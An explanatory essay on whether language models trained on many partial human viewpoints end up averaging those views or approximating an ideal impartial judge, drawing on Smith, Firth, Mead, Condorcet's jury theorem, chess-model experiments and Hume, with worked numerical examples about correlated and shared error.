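# Averaging human viewpoints or idealizing them: what language models learn from diverse text

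## An average of judges and an ideal judge are different things

A large language model learns to write by predicting text written by a very large number of people. Each of them had interests to protect, people to defend and only some of the facts. Opinions differ about what a model learns from all these partial perspectives together. Optimists think the biases cancel out and leave something close to a disinterested, well-informed judge. Sceptics expect a statistical blend that keeps every error the writers share. A third view is that a model could learn the standpoint of an ideal judge from the way people write about fairness, even though none of them ever occupied it. Other critics think an ideal judge is the wrong thing to aim at.

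Much of this disagreement depends on the difference between averaging and idealizing, which people tend to confuse when they talk about an "impartial view". Averaging combines the verdicts people actually give. Idealizing means working out what verdict they would give if they were better informed, had no stake in the matter and judged consistently.

### The flooded field

A mill pond overflows and ruins a farmer's field, and five villagers say the mill owner owes the farmer 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Some of the spread comes from attachment. The man who says 20 buys his flour on credit at the mill, and the woman who says 100 is the farmer's sister. But all five also believe the mill owner's false claim that the flood was unavoidable, so they are all estimating what a lucky man should give an unlucky neighbour. The mill owner could have opened a sluice gate the evening before, but left it shut.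 A judge who knew about the gate and had no tie to either man would say 120.

The mean of the five verdicts is 60, and so is the median. Trusting some villagers more than others does not help. Give them any weights w₁ to w₅ that are not negative and that add up to 1, and the weighted mean is

20w₁ + 40w₂ + 60w₃ + 80w₄ + 100w₅.

Every figure in that sum is between 20 and 100, and the weights add up to 1, so the total must also be between 20 and 100. Taking the most popular answer restricts the result further, to a figure that somebody named. Asking five hundred villagers who share the belief about the flood would make the estimate of 60 steadier but would not move it towards 120.

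Suppose the fair figure is 120 and the false belief lowers everybody's estimate by 60. The remaining errors are −40, −20, 0, +20 and +40. These add up to zero, so they cancel in the mean, which is still 60 too low. Errors are independent when the direction of one source's error doesn't help predict the direction of another's, and such errors tend to cancel in a large pool. A shared error is one that many sources make in the same direction, and pooling doesn't remove it.

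Idealizing changes what the villagers know and what influences them before they give their verdicts. Suppose they are told about the gate, imagined without the flour debt and the family tie, and asked again. If each now says something near 120, the mean will also be near 120. This is consistent with the bound on averages because the individual verdicts have changed. Since the mean depends on those verdicts, averaging can also agree with idealizing. If the five had known about the gate and differed only in whom they were fond of, their original mean might have been close to the informed judge's figure. But someone who sees only the average of 60 cannot tell whether it is right.

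### Smith's two tribunals

People hoped to get an impartial judge out of partial ones long before computing. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith began with real onlookers. He argued that a person who grew up in complete solitude could no more think about the merit of his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people provide that mirror, since a child can see in their faces whether they approve, and so learns to look at his own conduct as they would. If Smith's account ended there, conscience would only be a summary of other people's opinions.

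Smith's account goes further because it distinguishes two desires that are easy to confuse. People want praise, and they also want to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody ever gives it. His evidence is how praise feels when it rests on a mistake. Someone who applauds a man for a thing he never did "applauds not us, but another person", and Smith compares this to compliments on a complexion that is really paint. Conversely, a man who has behaved well in secret takes satisfaction in seeing himself as others "would regard him if they were better informed". This is idealizing in the exact sense, because he imagines how the same onlookers would react if their knowledge were corrected.

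Agreement by itself proves little. A man who has bribed all the judges in his lawsuit may win a unanimous decision, but the unanimity gives him no assurance that he was in the right. Nobody bribed the five villagers who agree that the flood was unavoidable, but their agreement is about as weak as evidence, since they all heard the claim from the mill owner.

Smith compares the two desires to two courts. The "man without", the actual onlooker, judges first. His sentence can be appealed to the "man within the breast", an imagined spectator who is impartial, which corrects for having a stake in the matter, and well informed, which corrects for ignorance. Smith explains the first correction by analogy with eyesight. The window he was writing at seemed large enough to hold a whole landscape of lawns, woods and distant mountains, and in the same way a small interest of our own seems larger than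 a stranger's greatest concern. We correct both errors by moving, at least in imagination, to a place about equally far from the two things we are comparing. To weigh two people's interests, we have to look "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either.

This place differs from a midpoint because the third person uses neither side's number. If the mill owner offers nothing and the farmer demands 300, the midpoint is 150, and the farmer can raise it to 200 by demanding 400.

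An imagined spectator is drawn entirely from real ones, so it is unclear how it could correct them. AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020), an online essay, finds two mechanisms in the text. The first is that other people feel a man's anger or delight less strongly than he does, so habitually seeing these feelings through their eyes cools them. The second is that repeatedly imagining other people's situations gives him practice in looking beyond his own. If he also wants to deserve approval, he has a reason to discount onlookers who are ignorant or have something to gain.

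Smith admits that the inner judge is not especially strong. When all the real onlookers loudly condemn a man, the imagined one defends him only "with fear and hesitation". Smith's example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom the authorities in Toulouse executed for the murder of his son, and who asked the monk attending the execution whether he too could believe him guilty. Smith's account also keeps a role for actual opinion, since other people's agreement matters more to us the less sure we are of our own judgment. This is why poets suffer over their critics and mathematicians mostly do not. The opinions of real spectators therefore serve as both evidence and pressure, and a person under attack may find it hard to tell which he is responding to.

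Readers disagree about how far the man within departs from the man without. The Smith scholar T. D. Campbell took the impartial spectator to be the normal reaction of a member of some group, or of a whole society, when observing other people's conduct. On that reading, a villager with no debt at the mill and no relative in the field would nearly qualify despite the false belief, and the spectator is close to a typical member of the public. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* argues for a more demanding reading in two stages. A societal spectator corrects misinformation and self-interest but may keep his society's biases, so a slaveholder can be scrupulously fair among slaveholders. A universal spectator puts no such limit on whose interests count.

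In Ben-Moshe's account, a person moves from one to the other through acquaintance. He learns more about people whom his society leaves out, imagines himself in their situation, then imagines being them in that situation, and finally counts their interests as equal to his own. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In 1788, Newton responded to people who called Africans savages. He reported that he had lived among Africans and had slept safely in a house full of trade goods with only a mat for a door.

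Smith's text supports some parts of this account more clearly than others. Ben-Moshe concedes that the text does not make it easy to say whether there is one spectator or one for each society. The phrase that best supports a single spectator, "the representative of mankind", comes from a passage that Smith replaced with a slightly different one in the sixth edition. His remarks on infanticide in ancient Greece, which he condemned although custom there had authorized it, also favour the demanding reading. The corrections for ignorance and self-interest have clearer support, since they run through the chapters on conscience, and they are enough to put the spectator's verdict outside the range of the actual ones. For example, an onlooker who knows about the sluice gate can say 120 whether he represents the village or mankind.

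### Firth's ideal observer

Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, traces what twentieth-century philosophers called ideal observer theory back to Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Smith. Theories in this tradition treat right and wrong somewhat like colours. Whether an act is right depends on how impartial spectators would react to it, much as whether a thing is red depends on how it looks to viewers.

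In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), the American philosopher Roderick Firth turned this into a definition. To call an act right, he argued, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. As Michael Campbell explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), "absolutism" here means that moral statements contain no hidden "I" or "we" whose meaning shifts with the speaker. "The mill owner acted wrongly" means the same thing whether the owner or the farmer says it. The definition then depends on what makes an observer ideal, and Firth lists six characteristics.

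The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. It knows about the gate, the height of the river, the value of the crop and what the owner was doing that evening. The definition requires only non-ethical knowledge because it would otherwise be circular. If the observer already had to know what was right, its reaction could not explain what being right consists in. The observer is also omnipercipient, which means that it can picture all of these facts vividly and at once, as if it were perceiving them. This is a separate requirement, because a villager could learn all about the flood from a full and accurate report without it making any impression on him.

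The ideal observer is also disinterested and dispassionate. A disinterested observer has no interests tied to particular people, such as wanting this farmer, my brother, to get his money. It can still have general interests, such as wanting people who lose a harvest through somebody's neglect to recover the cost. Being dispassionate is the same restriction applied to emotions. The observer feels no jealousy, personal hatred or self-love, so an old grudge against the mill owner can't affect its judgment. Someone can have one of these traits without the other, as when a stranger who stands to gain nothing takes a violent dislike to the owner's manner.

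A consistent observer reacts in the same way to the same act whenever it considers it. If it says 120 on Monday, it also says 120 on Thursday when the facts are the same and only the order of the witnesses has changed. Last, the observer is otherwise normal, meaning that it has the psychology of an ordinary human being in every respect the list does not mention. The definition needs this item because knowledge and neutrality alone do not make anyone feel anything, and without ordinary human responses there would be no reaction for the definition to refer to. It is also the only item on the list that describes what people are typically like.

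Firth considered giving his ideal observer love and compassion but decided against it, because he thought that whatever they contribute to good judgment comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them. Michael Campbell disagrees. His observer is properly informed, rational and benevolent, with a psychology that is otherwise as simple as possible, and he remarks that it has almost nothing in common with Firth's. The two observers might disagree about the mill. Campbell's, whose whole concern is the welfare of everyone involved, could well name a lower figure if paying 120 would ruin the owner and the farmer could manage on less. Since there is more than one way to idealize a judge, someone who says that a verdict is what an ideal judge would give still has to specify which ideal judge they mean.

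The ideal observer must also meet enormous demands. Firth wrote that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God", and critics have since asked how anyone could find out what such a being would feel. Ben-Moshe offers Smith's spectator as a more modest alternative, who has human sympathies and only as much knowledge as the case requires. This modest version is enough for the mill example, which also leaves open whether the observer's reaction makes 120 the right figure or merely detects that it is. Either way, the judge reaches 120 by knowing something that the villagers do not.

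### Mead's generalized other

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead describes a third figure between the poll and the ideal. He starts from an idea close to Smith's mirror, that a person becomes a self by taking up other people's attitudes towards him. *Mind Self and Society* explains this by contrasting play with games. A child at play takes on unconnected roles one after another, such as parent and then teacher. A child in a ball game has to keep all the other players' attitudes in mind at once, because what he should do with the ball depends on what each of them is ready to do. Mead calls this organized set of attitudes the "generalized other" and defines its attitude as "the attitude of the whole community".

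Property is the plainest example. When a man says "This is my property", he already has in himself the respect for the claim that his listeners will show, because everyone in the group has learned the same response. Mead thinks a dog guarding a bone will fight for it but does not take the attitude of the other dog.

The generalized other is the organized attitude of a group, which Mead distinguishes from the attitude of any separate individual, and it is not an arithmetical average. A baseball player learns how the nine fielding positions fit together. Knowing their mean position, a patch of ground roughly behind second base where there is usually nobody, would not help anyone play. But nothing in the definition corrects the community's mistakes. A person who joins a political party takes on its organized attitudes and responds to problems as the party does, even when the party is wrong.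 A villager who has fully absorbed the village's attitude to the flood believes that it was unavoidable.

Idealizing judges, unlike averaging them, requires changing them before taking their verdict. By this test, the generalized other belongs with averaging. It is even less idealized than Ben-Moshe's societal spectator, who may share the community's prejudices but has the facts right.

Mead's work gives some support to readers who place the generalized other nearer to an ideal. He held that the wider a society is, the more universal its common objects have to be, and the most inclusive group he described is everyone who can communicate through shared symbols. That group includes the farmer, the mill owner and any engineer who has inspected the gate. A person who had to answer to all of them could not rely for long on what one village happens to believe. Mead's theory has had a central role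 in the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*. Habermas developed this part of it towards a community of speakers that excludes nobody and settles questions by argument alone. Other readers point out that a modern person belongs to many groups and so has many generalized others, which brings the idea closer to the views of actual, local groups.

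Mead's wording probably cannot settle the question. He never published a monograph. The book appeared after his death and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was compiled from student notes and selections from unpublished manuscripts, so an argument that depends on his choice of the word "organized" has little support.

### Predicting the villagers

The basic training of a language model can look like a way of absorbing a community's attitudes in bulk. Developers collect a corpus, a very large body of text, and have the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. At each step the model therefore produces a distribution, a list of possible next tokens with a probability for each, rather than a single answer.

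Suppose ten villagers wrote down what the mill owner owes. One wrote 20, two wrote 40, four wrote 60, two wrote 80 and one wrote 100. A model that reproduced these frequencies would complete the sentence "The mill owner owes" with 60 40 per cent of the time, with 40 or 80 20 per cent of the time each, and with 20 or 100 10 per cent of the time each. This distribution is a mixture, a weighted combination of the distributions of several sources. Unlike a mean, a mixture keeps the villagers' answers separate, so each sample is an answer that one of them might give. The mode is the most probable answer, here 60.

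Users and developers can sharpen the distribution by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the software squares the five probabilities before rescaling, which raises the probability of 60 from 40 per cent to about 62 per cent, and as T approaches zero the model outputs 60 every time. The output then resembles that of one steady judge, but only because the minority answers have dropped out.

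As with averages, there is a limit on mixtures: a mixture can't give an answer a higher probability than the highest any one source gives it. If no villager would say 120, the mixture gives 120 a probability of zero, and changing the temperature leaves it at zero, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero.

Unlike frequency tables, actual models respond to context and combine things that no single document puts together. How far this takes them beyond a mixture is a large part of the dispute. A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Developers then usually turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses demonstrations of good answers, people's ratings or written principles. A developer could include "judge as an informed person with no stake would" in those principles. The model might follow that instruction well or badly, but the instruction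 would have come from the developer, not from the mix of villagers.

So a model may have acquired a trait in different ways. Its judgments can be steady because the sampling temperature is low or because it has learned what the cases have in common. Its neutrality between farmer and owner can come from opposite attachments that cancel out in the corpus, from passages in which people reason about fairness, or from a post-training principle. These sources will fail under different conditions. Of the traits on Firth's list, ordinary human responses are presumably the easiest to find in a large body of human writing. Complete knowledge looks the hardest, though a corpus contains many facts that no single villager knows.

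## The case that many partial views cancel out

In the mill example, the villagers' attachments cancelled out, but their shared belief about the flood remained. Optimists about language models think most human partiality is like those attachments. Nearly everyone favours their own side, but people are on different sides, so a model that learns from all of them should end up favouring nobody. The argument rests on a theorem about juries more than two centuries old. Since 2024 it has also had experimental support from models that play chess better than any of the people whose games they learned from.

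### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. Suppose a jury has to choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each juror votes for the correct one with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The votes are also independent, so learning that one juror is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the jury grows, and it approaches 1. (The jury needs an odd number of members, to rule out ties.)

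If three jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. The majority does better than a single juror because the other two correct him more often than they wrongly overrule him. Both are right when he is wrong 0.4 × 0.36 = 14.4 per cent of the time, and both are wrong when he is right 0.6 × 0.16 = 9.6 per cent of the time. In a larger jury, adding two jurors can change the verdict only when the existing votes are one apart. If p is each juror's chance of being right, corrections then outnumber mistakes in the same ratio of p to 1 − p, or three to two in this example.

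Small individual advantages add up in a majority vote. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that when every voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 93 per cent with 51 and 98 per cent with 101. With a smaller advantage, the crowd must be much larger. If every voter is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right 58 per cent of the time with 101 voters and 74 per cent with 1,001.

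A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), that does not make their errors independent, because a lying witness can mislead two jurors who have never spoken. The theorem also requires voters' average probability of being right to be above one half, though individual voters may differ in ability. If the average is below one half, the majority of a large group will probably be wrong. For example, if each of 101 voters is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

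We can't tell from the vote alone which of these situations the voters are in. Goodin and a co-author point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40 and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the average voter must be right either 60 or 40 per cent of the time.

Writing involves choosing among thousands of possible next words, rather than between two verdicts. List and Goodin extended the theorem to any number of options, with the most popular one winning. Voters no longer have to be right more than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. In one of their examples with five options, each voter has a 35 per cent chance of picking the correct option, a 20 per cent chance of picking one particular wrong option and a 15 per cent chance of picking each of the other three. These voters are wrong almost two times in three, but because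 their wrong votes are spread over four options, the correct option comes first about 97 per cent of the time with 101 voters.

A large group can still often be wrong if its members are only slightly more likely to pick the correct option than a wrong one. When each voter picks the correct option 21 per cent of the time and each wrong option at most 20 per cent of the time, 301 voters put the correct option first only 31 per cent of the time.

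Another version, for numerical estimates, is closer to the mill example. The mean of many independent estimates converges on the true figure if each estimate is correct on average, so that high and low ones balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this last condition suspicious but essential. The villagers' estimates don't meet it, because they are 60 too low on average.

### A model as the mean of its sources

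Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, applied this reasoning to generative models, which learn to produce more data like the data they have seen. They imagined k experts. Given a situation x, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). For every situation in the training data, chance picks one of the experts to answer, each with equal probability. A model that learns to predict these answers, with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, ends up with the mean of the experts' distributions:

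f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k.

This is the mixture from the mill example, with equal weights. Each answer has a reward, such as the chance of winning after a given chess move. Zhang and colleagues say that a model achieves "transcendence" if its expected reward exceeds that of the best expert it learned from.

Their Proposition 1 rules this out for a model that samples from f̄ unchanged. Drawing an answer from the mixture is equivalent to asking an expert picked at random, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

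Proposition 2 says that at temperatures near zero, the model always gives the mode of the mixture, the answer with the most total support among the experts. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning answer may have less than half of the support. They prove that a model beats its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the vote's winner beats that source. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the power rule given earlier, but it has the same limit.) The proposition doesn't guarantee that the winner is good. Whether a crowd's vote beats its best member is the kind of question that Condorcet's theorem addresses.

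Suppose two chess players reach a position with one good move. Each finds it 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, one loses a knight and the other loses a bishop. In an equal mixture of their moves, the good move has a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder has 30 per cent. A model that samples from this mixture at a temperature of 1 finds the good move 40 per cent of the time, as often as either player does. At a temperature near zero, it finds the good move almost every time. Each player is wrong more often than right, but they make different mistakes, so the good move is the most likely one in the mixture.

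Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature works in two idealized cases. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes gives a random one. The right answer is still his most common, so a model can outperform him by leaving out the mistakes. In the second, each expert knows one field and guesses at random outside it. Suppose there are ten such experts, each with a different field, and every question has twenty possible answers. For any question, one expert knows the answer and the other nine each guess it 5 per cent of the time, so the right answer has a probability of 14.5 per cent in the mixture and each wrong answer has 4.5 per cent. At a low temperature, the model answers correctly in all ten fields, even though nine tenths of the answers it learned from were guesses. This result depends on the guesses being spread evenly. If the nine experts favoured the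 same wrong answer, that answer could easily become the most probable one, and the model would give it instead.

### The chess test

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games that people played on lichess.org between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on the games of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. The training data presented each game as a line of text with the moves and the result, but didn't include the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model on 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

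At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95 per cent against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the best players in its training data, which is consistent with Proposition 1.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers also took 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and compared the moves it made at a temperature of 0.001 with moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from about 23 to 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play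 reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder differently, a vote among them will usually avoid the blunder.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. A player rated 1000 might play roughly like one rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, in which case removing those mistakes leaves play at about 1500. But a player rated 1500 may not play like one rated 2000 with random mistakes added, because there may be things about chess that hardly anyone rated 1500 understands.

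They checked this explanation by measuring how varied the moves were in each set of games. For positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, they calculated the entropy of the players' choices, which is high when players choose many different moves about equally often and low when most choose the same one. They then divided it by the highest value possible given the number of legal moves. Average entropy was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for those rated up to 1300 and lowest for those rated up to 1500, as their explanation predicts.

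This evidence is suggestive and comes from three sets of games. Positions common enough to measure come mainly from openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions occur only once. Entropy measures how much players disagree, which isn't quite the same as whether their mistakes are independent. Two models trained on different players finished at about the same rating, and the third did no better, so there may be a limit near 1500 on what a network of this size can learn this way.

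After about the fifteenth move, a model usually faces a position that nobody in its training data faced, so there are no moves from that position to count as votes. It has to work out which earlier positions are similar and what their players would do now. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' internal representations grouped positions by who was winning, which may explain how votes from earlier positions carry over to new ones. A model judging a new moral case would also need to find similar earlier cases, but people are more likely to disagree about which moral cases are similar.

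The researchers found that lower temperatures also helped outside chess, improving how well several language models with up to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. But they caution that low temperature offers no evidence of new abstract reasoning, "but just denoising of errors".

### A hundred sources who each know a fifth of the facts

Researchers can't use real chess players to measure exactly how much independence matters, because nobody controls the players' mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, instead used simulated sources whose mistakes they could control. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names of people, places and other things with invented ones, so that a model could not have seen the facts before. For each fact, a source had a fixed chance of being given the truth,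 and otherwise was given a plausible falsehood of the same type, such as the wrong country for somebody's birthplace. The researchers generated short paragraphs stating each source's version of the facts, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs.

With 100 sources that each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of an individual source.

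List and Goodin's extension of the jury theorem explains how sources that are usually wrong can produce a model that is usually right. Suppose that on a typical question, about 20 of 100 sources give the true answer and the other 80 are spread evenly across 40 plausible wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 2 votes, so the true answer wins with about 20. The number of sources matters because, with only a few, several could make the same mistake by chance and outvote the truth.

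The experiment is strong evidence that a language model can extract a signal from writers who are mostly mistaken. It shows much less about how often human writers' errors are independent, because Abreu and colleagues chose the errors independently at random. They note that people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. They also describe how a model can outperform its sources without needing errors to cancel, either by relying on the sources that know the topic or by combining what different sources know.

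### Neuman's view from everywhere

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way for partial people to choose fair principles for their society. In his "original position", they choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model may approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than subtracting them as Rawls did. Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the "view from nowhere", Thomas Nagel's phrase for a standpoint detached from any particular person.

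This reversal would avoid two difficulties with the veil. People can't really forget who they are, so a wealthy man who imagines himself behind it is still influenced by a lifetime of being wealthy. And if people could forget, they would lose knowledge that bears on justice. A person who sets aside his race may also have to set aside what he has learned about racism from experiencing it. A language model has no class or family to forget, and it can draw on the testimony of employers and workers, rich and poor.

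This idea appeals partly because a model has no personal stake in issues such as taxes or trade. But a model with no stake can still learn from one-sided text, just as a clerk with no interest in a case can copy out a litigant's one-sided letter. Neuman accepts that models depend entirely on human text for what they know, and adds that even their lack of a stake may not last once they become agents with long-term objectives. The case for impartiality therefore depends on the partial views in the text balancing out, whether or not the model has anything to gain.

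It also matters what the model accumulates. Neuman mentions the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined a person choosing among social arrangements without knowing who he is, but with an equal chance of being anyone. If he maximizes his expected utility, he will prefer the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Subtracting identity is equivalent here to averaging over identities. But Harsanyi averages people's welfare, while a model trained on opinions learns an average of what people write.

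Suppose repairing the sluice would cost ten villagers 1 each and save the farmer 30, and everyone votes in their own financial interest. The repair loses by ten votes to one. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being any of the eleven, would expect to gain about 1.8 from the repair and would support it, if money is a fair measure of welfare here. A model that had only pooled the votes would reject it. To reach the chooser's answer, the model would have to learn from the farmer's account how much he stands to lose and give that loss its proper weight. This is possible because people write about their losses as well as their opinions.

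Neuman treats the view from everywhere as a hypothesis, to be tested partly by swapping identities. He warns that a corpus is not a set of "equally weighted votes", because affluent and educated people produce more of the text and others often appear only in descriptions by outsiders. Influence also depends on how often a position is repeated and how coherent it is, so a small but articulate school of thought may affect a model more than a widespread intuition that few people put into words. And a model that sounds impartial may have picked up the conventions of professional writing, or the preferences of the people who did its post-training.

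### Hume's true critics

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* suggests a similar argument about art. Hume thought beauty is a feeling in the viewer or reader, and people's feelings about books and paintings differ enormously. Yet people have admired some works for centuries. Hume took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of "true judges", who notice fine detail, have long practice in an art, have compared many works, are free from prejudice and have good sense.

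A language model looks like a promising candidate for Hume's ideal critic. It has processed far more poetry and poetry criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime, which gives it something like practice and comparison. It can pick up small differences in wording and rhythm, and it has no friends or rivals among the poets. One might object that taste, for Hume, begins with feeling, and the model feels nothing when it reads a poem. A defender can reply that the model has learned from the results of other people's feelings, such as which poems readers quote and which novels they still praise. On this view, its verdict summarizes human admiration, so the model needs no feelings of its own.

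Hume's appeal to time is one of the better reasons to expect prejudices to cancel out. A bad poet may be popular for a while because he has powerful friends or agrees with the politics of the day. Readers a century later, in another country, have different friends and different politics. If a poem pleases both groups, the explanation is more likely to be something in the poem than their prejudices. A corpus that covers many periods and places therefore contains judges whose errors are more nearly independent than those of any group of contemporaries.

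Judges' biases don't have to cancel exactly for the group to reach the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem by Morreau in which judges grade a painting as beautiful, neutral or ugly, and the group adopts the median grade. A judge's bias is the difference between the chance of grading too high and the chance of grading too low. With enough independent judges of the same ability, the median is almost certain to be right as long as each judge's bias is smaller than the judge's chance of being right. Suppose the painting is neutral, and each judge has a 30 per cent chance of calling it neutral, a 45 per cent chance of calling it beautiful and a 25 per cent chance of calling it ugly. The bias is 20 points, which is less than 30, so the median of many grades will almost certainly be neutral. However, the most common grade will be "beautiful", which is the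 answer a model would give at a low temperature. To benefit from Morreau's theorem, somebody would have to draw many answers from the model and take the median.

A larger difference between a model and Hume's critics is whose judgments count. Hume relied on a few people with unusual qualifications rather than an average of everyone's taste. He knew that they would be hard to identify, since good critics are the people who recognize good works and good works are the ones that good critics recognize. Ordinary training on text includes careless reviews along with careful ones. A large corpus provides practice and comparison fairly directly, but freedom from prejudice has to come from prejudices cancelling out or from some way of giving the better critics more weight.

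### What moral errors would have to be like

Jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "correctness-apt". A chess move can be wrong because it can lose a game, and judgments about the facts Abreu and colleagues used can be wrong because they decided in advance which facts were true. The argument carries over to morals only if moral verdicts can also be mistaken, and whether values and preferences are correctness-apt is more controversial than whether beliefs are.

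List and Goodin contrast this approach with a purely procedural view of democracy, on which an outcome is right because it came from the right procedure and there is no independent fact for voters to find. If there is no independent fact about fairness either, voters make no errors about it that could cancel out. The majority's decision may still have authority, but a language model that matched it would not, because the people whose text it learned from never took part in a vote.

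The optimist can use Firth's definition and doesn't have to believe in moral facts that are independent of all human reactions. If the mill owner owes whatever an ideal observer would have him pay, and that is 120, then a villager who says 100 is wrong by 20. The choice of observer still matters, because verdicts that scatter around the figure Firth's observer would name could be consistently too high or too low by the standard of Michael Campbell's observer.

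Moral partiality must also behave like independent error. The best reason to think it does is that each person's self-interest favours a different person. If every villager exaggerates what others owe him and plays down what he owes them, they all have the same fault, but whether it makes a villager's figure for the flood too high or too low depends on whose side he is on. Many people are also on different sides at different times, as when a shopkeeper who complains about late payers is late with his own rent.

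Suppose the villagers find out about the gate, so ignorance no longer biases them all in the same direction. Half are friends of the farmer and half are friends of the mill owner. Each gives the fair figure of 120 in 40 per cent of cases. Otherwise, the farmer's friends say 160 and the owner's friends say 80. In the mixture, 120 has a probability of 40 per cent, while 80 and 160 have 30 per cent each. A model at a low temperature outputs 120 every time, although each villager gives a biased figure in most cases. This is the strongest form of the optimist's argument, and it has the same structure as the example of the two chess players.

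Now suppose the villagers are more loyal and give the fair figure only 20 per cent of the time, with 80 and 160 at 40 per cent each. The mean is still 120, but at a low temperature the model will output either 80 or 160. A vote produces the fair answer only if that answer is more popular than each of the partial ones, which in this example means it must make up more than a third of the verdicts. Low temperature is therefore least likely to produce a fair answer in polarized disputes, where few people on either side concede anything.

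The balance between the sides also matters. If the villagers again give the fair figure 40 per cent of the time, but the owner's friends write nine tenths of the text, the probability of 80 rises to 54 per cent. The model at a low temperature then gives that figure, and even the mean falls to about 101. This happens without anyone becoming more biased, because the owner's friends have written more, which is the kind of imbalance that Neuman describes in real corpora.

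A developer could correct it by giving the farmer's friends more weight, if the corpus includes their side of the story. Slants cancel out only when the corpus contains an opposite for each one. The two groups of friends balance each other, but neither makes up for the missing view of a hired man who lost his harvest wages in the flood, if he wrote nothing and nobody wrote on his behalf.

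## The case that a blend keeps what its sources share

Sceptics accept that independent errors cancel, but they doubt that people's moral errors are independent enough for this to help much. They add that the methods for removing independent error leave shared error in place or make it worse. The hired man's missing account is part of the problem, but the false belief that all five villagers picked up from the mill owner is a more serious part.

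### What correlation does to an average

Suppose each judge's error on a question is the sum of a bias b, which all the judges share, and a personal error. The personal error averages zero over many questions and has variance s², so its typical size is s. The personal errors of any two judges have correlation r. When r is 0, one judge's personal error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, their personal errors are always equal.

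To find the variance of the mean of n judges, add up the variances and covariances of their personal parts. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the total by n² gives

s²/n + (n − 1)rs²/n = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The mean therefore has an error of b plus a random part with this variance. With s = 10 and a thousand judges, the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.3 if r = 0, but about 5.5 if r = 0.3. Replacing one judge with a thousand divides the typical size of the random part by about thirty in the first case and by less than two in the second. The bias b is the same in both cases.

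More judges would hardly help, because n appears only in the term (1 − r)/n, which is already tiny. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, gives the effective number of independent judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which approaches 1/r as n grows. If r = 0.3, either a thousand or a million judges are worth about 3.3 independent ones.

Correlated errors even out over many questions, but a constant bias does not. A rumour may push everybody's estimate too high in one dispute, and another may push it too low in the next, whereas b shifts the estimates in the same direction every time. Within a single dispute the two have the same effect, and we can't tell from the villagers' figures which one is present.

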